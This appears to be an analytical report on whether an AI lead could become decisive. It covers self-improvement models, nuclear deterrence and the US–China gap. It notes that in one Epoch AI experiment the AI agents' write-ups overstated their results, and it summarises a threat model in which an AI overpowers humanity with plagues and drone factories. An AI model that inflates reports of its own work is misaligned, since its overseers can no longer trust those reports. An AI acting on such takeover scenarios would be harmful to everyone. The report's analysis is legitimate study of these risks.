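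Tadepalli also argues that r leaves out half of the problem. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one, so some number of first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds that implausible, and separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

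Self-sustaining acceleration in Tadepalli's model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Capability's return of 3.45 seems comfortably above the threshold of 1, though its interval also extends below 1. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose.

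In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI capability in points on an index from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That is below the threshold, but they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

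Ord thinks a true hyperbola is harder to achieve than these models imply, because they treat improvement as continuous. But a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that capability can go to infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit in before then. That can't happen if every cycle takes at least, say, a week, however much each one adds to capability.

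This affects the rows of the table with the largest ratios. A ratio of 27 one week before T assumes that AI is turning one improvement into the next within days. Developers can redesign the software around a model in that time, but training a much better model takes far longer. Growth with a minimum cycle time can still be faster than exponential for a while, so a follower could fall far behind, but not infinitely far behind by a particular date.

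### Could a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run their AI assistants. If the number of experiments limits progress, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson starts from a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

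Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The speed of AI progress depends on compute and research labour, and the parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, progress has a maximum speed even with unlimited labour. With equal weights on compute and labour, a ρ of −0.4, which matches one estimate for American manufacturing, gives a maximum of about 6 times today's speed. A ρ of −0.2 gives about 32 times. Estimates from across the economy imply maximums between 2 and about 100 times today's speed.

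Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Also, when AI software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

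A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better software doesn't let developers run more of them. Davidson answers that the largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, making such experiments scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving. He expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, so that limited compute would slow the later stages of an explosion but not the early ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that developers could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

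The data don't settle the dispute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that labour could readily replace compute in their main model, but hardly at all when they allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the best models. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out compute for training and experiments, so a severe shortage of compute for either could stop an explosion even if both of his conditions hold.

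Even if a bottleneck prevents an explosion, the leader might still gain an enormous lead. At 32 times today's speed, it would make 16 years of progress at today's rate in six months. At 6 times today's speed, it would make three years of progress. Amodei's comparison of medieval swordsmen with Second World War Marines also involves three years, but he was describing three years of the rapid progress he expects, not three at today's rate.

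### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that this prediction rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He also thinks its defenders haven't supplied the very good evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that his article may be among the strongest available against the idea.

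Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Cunningham and colleagues agree that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, and that past improvement in AI algorithms has not been enough to sustain itself. But AI software, unlike farming or chipmaking, might create its own researchers, so the calculations above weigh the growth in automated labour against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad's objection makes a high value of r less likely, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

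Thorstad also argues that the slowest necessary step will hold up the rest, so making one part of the process infinitely fast helps little if another still takes months. Davidson replies that AI developers have several routes to better systems, including smaller experiments and better software around existing models, and need only one that isn't blocked by a lack of compute. Ord's work on generation times gives Thorstad some support, because the fastest of these routes will probably run out of improvements soon unless the underlying model also changes.

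He also points to physical limits, since chips can't shrink forever and they need energy and materials. These limits make it very likely that growth will stop somewhere, as the logistic path assumes, but it could stop before or after one country has pulled far ahead. An explosion could stall at one of the lower ceilings that Ord describes.

Thorstad's last objection matters most for the value of a lead. In areas such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. If that holds for AI generally, each doubling of effective compute adds about the same gain in performance, and a leader with 27 times its rival's effective compute is fewer than five doublings ahead.

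Ord replies that progress that looks linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as chess ratings show. He also proves that switching from a measure to its logarithm doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. His reply weakens the objection as an argument against an explosion, but a government can't use it to judge whether five steps of performance would win a war. The logarithmic scale may be more realistic for that purpose.

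A lead of a few months could still become large even if Thorstad is right about the intelligence explosion. If the pace of AI progress rose tenfold and then levelled off, growth would fall short of the kind he disputes, but a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Before the evidence from 2026, experts' estimates of the chance of explosive technological progress depended heavily on how soon it would have to happen. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that respondents' median estimate for explosive progress within two years was only 20%. For a lead of months to become overwhelming,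 progress would need to accelerate on the shorter timescale.

Progress has sped up since then. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the acceleration at his company using internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November report, which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

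In the exponential example, doubling the pace would make a six-month lead worth a ratio of 4 instead of 2. That helps the leader, but it is still far from the hyperbolic figures, which would require the speed-up itself to keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ord's mathematics is a reason for caution about such extrapolations, because one can't tell from measurements over a short period whether a process will explode. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive, but the curve would never become vertical if that pattern continued.

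AI has done much worse when it has had to invent something important alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to come up with a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

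A single technique is a narrow test, and a company could double its pace without AI that invents new methods unaided. Agents can write the code, run the experiments and fix the infrastructure while people decide what to try. The Decoder describes GPT-5.6 Sol carrying out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the whole model family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

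That division of labour matters for Tadepalli's second condition. As long as people have to choose the direction of research, their limited time can delay the rest of the work. A leader whose AI could also choose the direction would remove that constraint, and might then widen its lead over a follower whose AI was only slightly worse.

Software already accounts for much of AI's progress. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the best models, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms explain 46% of the growth and more compute explains the rest. That makes a software-driven acceleration more believable, because AI can improve software without waiting for new factories. But if the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to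 improve about twice as fast to maintain the present pace.

Governments and companies could also choose to stop the feedback loop early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If the United States adopted them, it would give up the fastest way to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

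## Could superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence?

A country with superintelligence could dominate China or Russia only if it could stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that preventing retaliation is impossible, but several difficult operations would have to succeed almost perfectly at the same time, and most would require years of construction beforehand. In a March 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more to the outcome of an AGI race than AGI itself, since the winner won't "rule the world" if deterrence survives.

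### What a second strike protects

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single kind of attack can destroy them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, explained their argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think nuclear weapons make the outcome of a dispute depend less on which side is stronger and more on which will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can threaten to escalate over anything it cares about enough.

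The political scientist James Fearon makes the same point in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon accepts that AI could decide smaller contests, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he doubts it would let any country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state.

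Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who take the prospect of dominance more seriously, draw a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* between two strengths of AI-made "superweapons". Some would give "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. Others would give a "strategic monopoly", which would break deterrence and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over China or Russia.

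### How well would an attack have to work?

An attacker could destroy a rival's weapons before launch, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably combine all three, since good missile defences can make up for an imperfect first strike.

Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90% of them. If the rival fires the remaining 100 and missile defences have a 95% chance of stopping each one, five will land on average. If the interceptions are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 0.6%. Even a 90% chance of stopping them all would require defences that stop each warhead 99.9% of the time. An attack that missed one submarine could leave the rival with more than 100 warheads, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

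Specialists disagree about how useful it would be to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American governments have long aimed for "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That difference matters greatly once a nuclear war seems likely, but it is a much weaker reason to start one, since a government that attacked in peacetime to gain dominance would be choosing to lose cities it could have kept. Still, being able to limit the damage could strengthen the United States' bargaining position by making its threats more credible.

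### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find, track and destroy every missile submarine at sea within minutes of attacking the rival's other nuclear forces. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest of today's submarines. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how this might work. Radar satellites could detect the faint wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Satellites with lidar, which measures depth using pulses of light, could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both methods give only temporary sightings,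 so underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

The drones may be the weakest part of this plan. Winter-Levy points out that most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. Drones covering waters close to Russia or China would also be exposed to sabotage. The defender could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, countries could move them to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Satellites could still search a lake, but it would be very hard to get enemy drones into one.

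Submarines haven't always been this hard to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but American tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. A country's forces can be temporarily vulnerable, but an attacker can rely on this only if all of them are vulnerable at once. A smaller improvement in tracking could still cause alarm. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

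Mobile launchers look more vulnerable to AI. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures that could train an AI to recognise them. AI could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. It can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, drive faster and move at night or under cloud. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

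AI could also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks it might preserve deterrence by acting as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a possible superweapon, because an attacker could use deception to hide its intentions. Both uses are plausible, but the defender has the easier task because it needs to hide only a few of its weapons from an attacker that has to find them all.

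The locations of silos are known, but their missiles can launch very quickly, so an attacker would have to hit them before the other government decided to fire. Pimpale thinks submarines could do this with missiles on low trajectories, which cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He also expects greater accuracy to allow much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. If he is right, moral revulsion would restrain leaders less than it did in the Cold War.

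### Near-perfect missile defence

A missile defence system has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Aschenbrenner argues that better technology can solve the problem of missile defence, citing an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would have meant three nuclear explosions. He also expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If interceptors failed independently, far fewer would be enough. Two layers of defence that each stopped 95% of warheads would let only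 one in 400 through. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next, so adding more of the same kind may help much less than it would if failures were independent.

Pimpale bases his case on cost. In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. If interceptors then cost $100,000, it would become worthwhile to build more of them.

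But that price would require a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile, and decoys are much cheaper than either. Even a tenfold reduction would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating those costs would make rockets only two to three times cheaper, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Some parts could become much cheaper. A device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

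Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a country worried about missile defence might hide small nuclear devices in its rival's territory, and asks why this should be harder than smuggling drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. A border force equipped with AI might catch most smuggled devices, but like missile defences, it would have to be nearly perfect.

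### Cyberattack on command and control

AI can already find and exploit software flaws, so a cyberattack may be the most plausible way for a country that leads in AI to interfere with nuclear retaliation. Nuclear forces depend on networks that detect attacks, inform leaders and transmit their orders. The American network includes more than 150 systems. Winter-Levy thinks such networks almost certainly contain vulnerabilities, although AI will help defenders find them too.

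The attacker would have to disable many separate systems at the same time and keep them disabled while other forces destroyed the weapons. Fearon expects a cyberattack on communications to disrupt them only temporarily. Malware that physically damaged the weapons, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, might disable them for longer, but the rival could eventually repair or replace them.

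The attacker also could not be confident that its malware would work. Testing it on the real network could reveal the plan or look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to test it on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of its rival's most secret systems.

A country can protect itself by disconnecting its nuclear systems from other networks, using several kinds of communication and keeping some codes on paper. It can also arrange to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had a system, Perimeter, designed to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. An attacker that cut communications could therefore provoke the launch it was trying to prevent. Pimpale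 is much more optimistic than Fearon about a disarming strike, but even he thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects that flaws discovered by AI would instead let an attacker confuse or delay those systems.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Superintelligence might find a way to overcome nuclear deterrence that no human strategist has considered. Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sneak into a rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, or a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows for a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among the superweapons they discuss, and compare a country that alone had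 superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. On this view, humans cannot list what a far superior intelligence might invent, just as the Aztecs could not have predicted European weapons.

Fearon calls the unlimited version of this argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone can assume any ability that physics allows, no defence can be good enough. He adds that racing still wouldn't make sense in that case, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

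He also suggests some limits that would apply to any intelligence. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a general's choice between plans if the general tossed a coin in private, or make exact forecasts of complex events such as wars. Geist goes further and argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

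These limits make perfect prediction impossible, but an attacker might not need it. For example, choosing a course by coin toss doesn't help a submarine if a drone is already following it. Human ignorance is therefore a good reason not to treat a disarming strike as impossible, but it isn't evidence that any particular weapon will work or that superintelligence would discover one during a short lead.

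The leaders of the attacking country would also have to believe their AI. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told, with 100% certainty, that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons. Acting on that advice could mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States could test parts of the plan, for example by tracking its own submarines, but it could never rehearse the whole attack against an enemy trying to hide. Even when it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, for several years after 1945, it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

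### From an idea to a fielded force

A new weapon requires procurement, production, testing and training. Fearon stresses that each stage involves many small decisions on which people and organisations want different things. Superintelligence could improve their plans without resolving these conflicts. Robots might replace many of the workers, but someone would still have to build the robots and the factories.

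Some of these delays are long. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. A missile shield or an ocean-wide sensor network would be at least as difficult to build. AI might shorten the work considerably, but rivals could watch the satellites go up and start on countermeasures.

Software can reach armed forces much sooner, perhaps within weeks, as Anthropic expects for new targeting skills. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking, even before the systems were widely deployed. A country could also use better AI to analyse the intelligence it already collects. Its rivals might not notice the improvement, so they would have no reason to change how they move or hide their weapons. Winter-Levy thinks this is one way a dangerous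 period of vulnerability could arise, especially if AI advanced very fast.

An attacker that used software to find a submarine would still need weapons to sink it. During a six-month lead, it would have to rely mainly on the missiles, ships and satellites it already had. It might interrupt communications for a while and search existing data much more effectively, which could endanger a country with few, poorly hidden weapons. Against Russia or China, the attacker would probably need years to build enough sensors and interceptors, unless superintelligence found an unexpected shortcut or expanded industry extraordinarily fast.

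The defender also faces delays. It can put up netting or deploy decoys quickly, but new submarines take a long time to build, and a government may be slow to admit that its existing ones are vulnerable. The outcome depends on whether the leader gains its advantage faster than the defender adapts.

### Ways around deterrence

A country leading in AI might try to make a rival's nuclear weapons irrelevant without destroying them, for example through persuasion. Fearon concedes that there would be little defence against AI that could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, but he considers such a capability "fanciful". He expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. Manipulating or blackmailing a few officers seems more plausible than persuading a whole nation, but to prevent retaliation it would have to work on enough people in every separate part of the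 rival's nuclear forces.

An advantage could also build up gradually. Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a sudden jump to vastly superhuman intelligence would be sufficient for world domination but not necessary. A fairly small edge in one crucial ability might be enough if attack is easier than defence. In his example, an AI releases deadly plagues that overwhelm medical defences, then uses drone factories to build its own infrastructure.

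Sotala was writing about an AI attacking humanity. If a state used a disease as a weapon, its own citizens could catch it, and its rival's submarines would still be at sea. The state would need an edge in something that prevented retaliation, such as tracking submarines. It might gain that edge without being far ahead in AI generally, but slow progress would also give its rival more time to respond. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made a related argument from historical cases, but later added a note saying that the argument contained a big mistake.

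Economic growth is a more promising way around deterrence. A White House paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether this could go much further. If AI and robots can do all the work, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output. In the simplest model, output then grows hyperbolically, as AI capability does in the compounding case:

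Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster. The leader starts with 60% of world output, and the other countries, treated as a single economy, have 40%. By the time the leader's economy has grown tenfold, it is six times as large as the others combined. When it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times as large.

The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, or more than half with its allies. The bigger obstacle is that other countries can copy new technology. For example, American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, and the resulting machines would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world only through a determined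 effort to stop technology from spreading, which would mean giving up profitable trade.

Sytsma simulated a similar contest between two economies. The leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of its initial lead and how quickly investment responded. In about a fifth of runs, the two economies were on course to converge. These figures are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the model's inputs evenly from wide ranges. In about five-eighths of the range for technology, the leader's advantage reinforces itself, and 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap used values from that part of the range.

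Wealth alone wouldn't let the leader give orders to a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it give up its weapons. But an enormously richer country could eventually afford a much better missile shield. It could also leave its rival alone and take control of most resources elsewhere, including in space, where nearly all the sun's energy goes unused. China might then remain safe within its borders but lose almost all its influence beyond them. In Sytsma's simulations, even the fastest kind of economic dominance took about ten years on average, so the leader would have to stay ahead long after it first built AGI.

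## How far ahead is the United States?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about as capable as American models from four to eight months earlier. The American advantage in compute is much larger, and it gives the United States its best chance of lengthening that lead.

### The gap between models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests Chinese models against American ones. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability:

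p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5's odds of completing any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time.

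The Beijing company Z.ai came closer in June with GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall performance. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), applied Epoch's method to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Kimi K3 scored between two American models released roughly four and five months earlier. For cyber skills alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from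 six to ten through most of 2025.

| Who measured it | What they compared with American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models, all skills | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all skills | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
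| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, all skills | 4 to 5, or 6 from long-run trends |

Reports from autumn 2026 differ on the size of the US lead. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

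### Why the estimates disagree

A 3% gap and a gap of several months can both be correct, because percentages depend on how hard the tests are. On one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. An average over mostly easy tests makes the two countries look almost equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June is 6%. The effect of easy tests is a reason to be cautious about both figures.

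Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own tests showed V4 Pro only about two months behind. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 points out that none of the 35 covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. CAISI's estimates deserve more weight than the companies' because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which gave developers less opportunity to train for them.

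The gap tends to be wider on long, difficult tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber exercises, but nearly seven months behind when attacking a whole simulated network. Kimi K3 showed the same weakness in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reaching step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser. The strongest models did so about 20 times.

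The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. If American models refuse most requests to write exploits, a Chinese developer distilling them would have few good examples to copy.

Many comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But the gap in capability was as large as OpenAI's gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took about eight months, so a short lag can mean a large gap when the leading models have just improved sharply. Anthropic says that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models closed, so open-weight models may also stop being a good guide to China's progress.

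Because of unreleased models, the true gap could be wider or narrower than it looks. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its selected partners did. A Chinese company could be holding back a strong model too, but American companies have had more reason to delay releases because they test more thoroughly for safety. scaling01 guesses that this makes the real lead about a month longer than released models show.

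All the lags in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. A government may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. Using trends up to July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This projected lead is longer than the lags in the table because Mythos Preview was a large jump, but the forecast could easily be wrong.

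### The gap in compute

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of about 1% to 2% for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In that estimate, Huawei makes the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. The estimates differ partly because the first compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while the second compares it with the whole United States, where Google and Amazon also design AI chips.

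Installed computing power is much less lopsided. The United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%, about five to one, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis reported by Just Security. China's share is far larger than Huawei's output would suggest, mainly because Chinese companies have obtained foreign chips. Anthropic cites a study's projection that the ratio will reach about 11 to one if the United States tightens its controls.

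Policy could also narrow the US lead in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029.

### How a lead leaks

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with about a fifth of the compute, so they must be getting help from elsewhere or using their chips unusually well, and they seem to be doing both.

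Anyone can copy published research for free. American companies and universities could publish less, but that would slow their own researchers, who build on each other's papers. They might also lose access to Chinese work in return. China produces 41% of top AI papers by Stanford's count. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, the commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project, notes that most leading Chinese labs openly publish details of their models.

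Distillation lets a follower copy skills without knowing how the leader developed them. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. In April 2026 the White House science office called such campaigns "industrial-scale", according to CNAS (2026). Reuters found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

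Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. scaling01 notes that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on a popular index since autumn 2025. But even without copying, following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and criticises the American accusations of theft.

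American companies can reduce distillation by checking customers' identities, blocking suspicious accounts and sharing information about attacks. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. The companies' measures inconvenience honest customers and will miss some copying, particularly if a lab needs only a modest number of answers or uses the American model to grade its own model's work. Keeping the best models private would work better, but the companies would lose revenue and Americans would lose access to the models.

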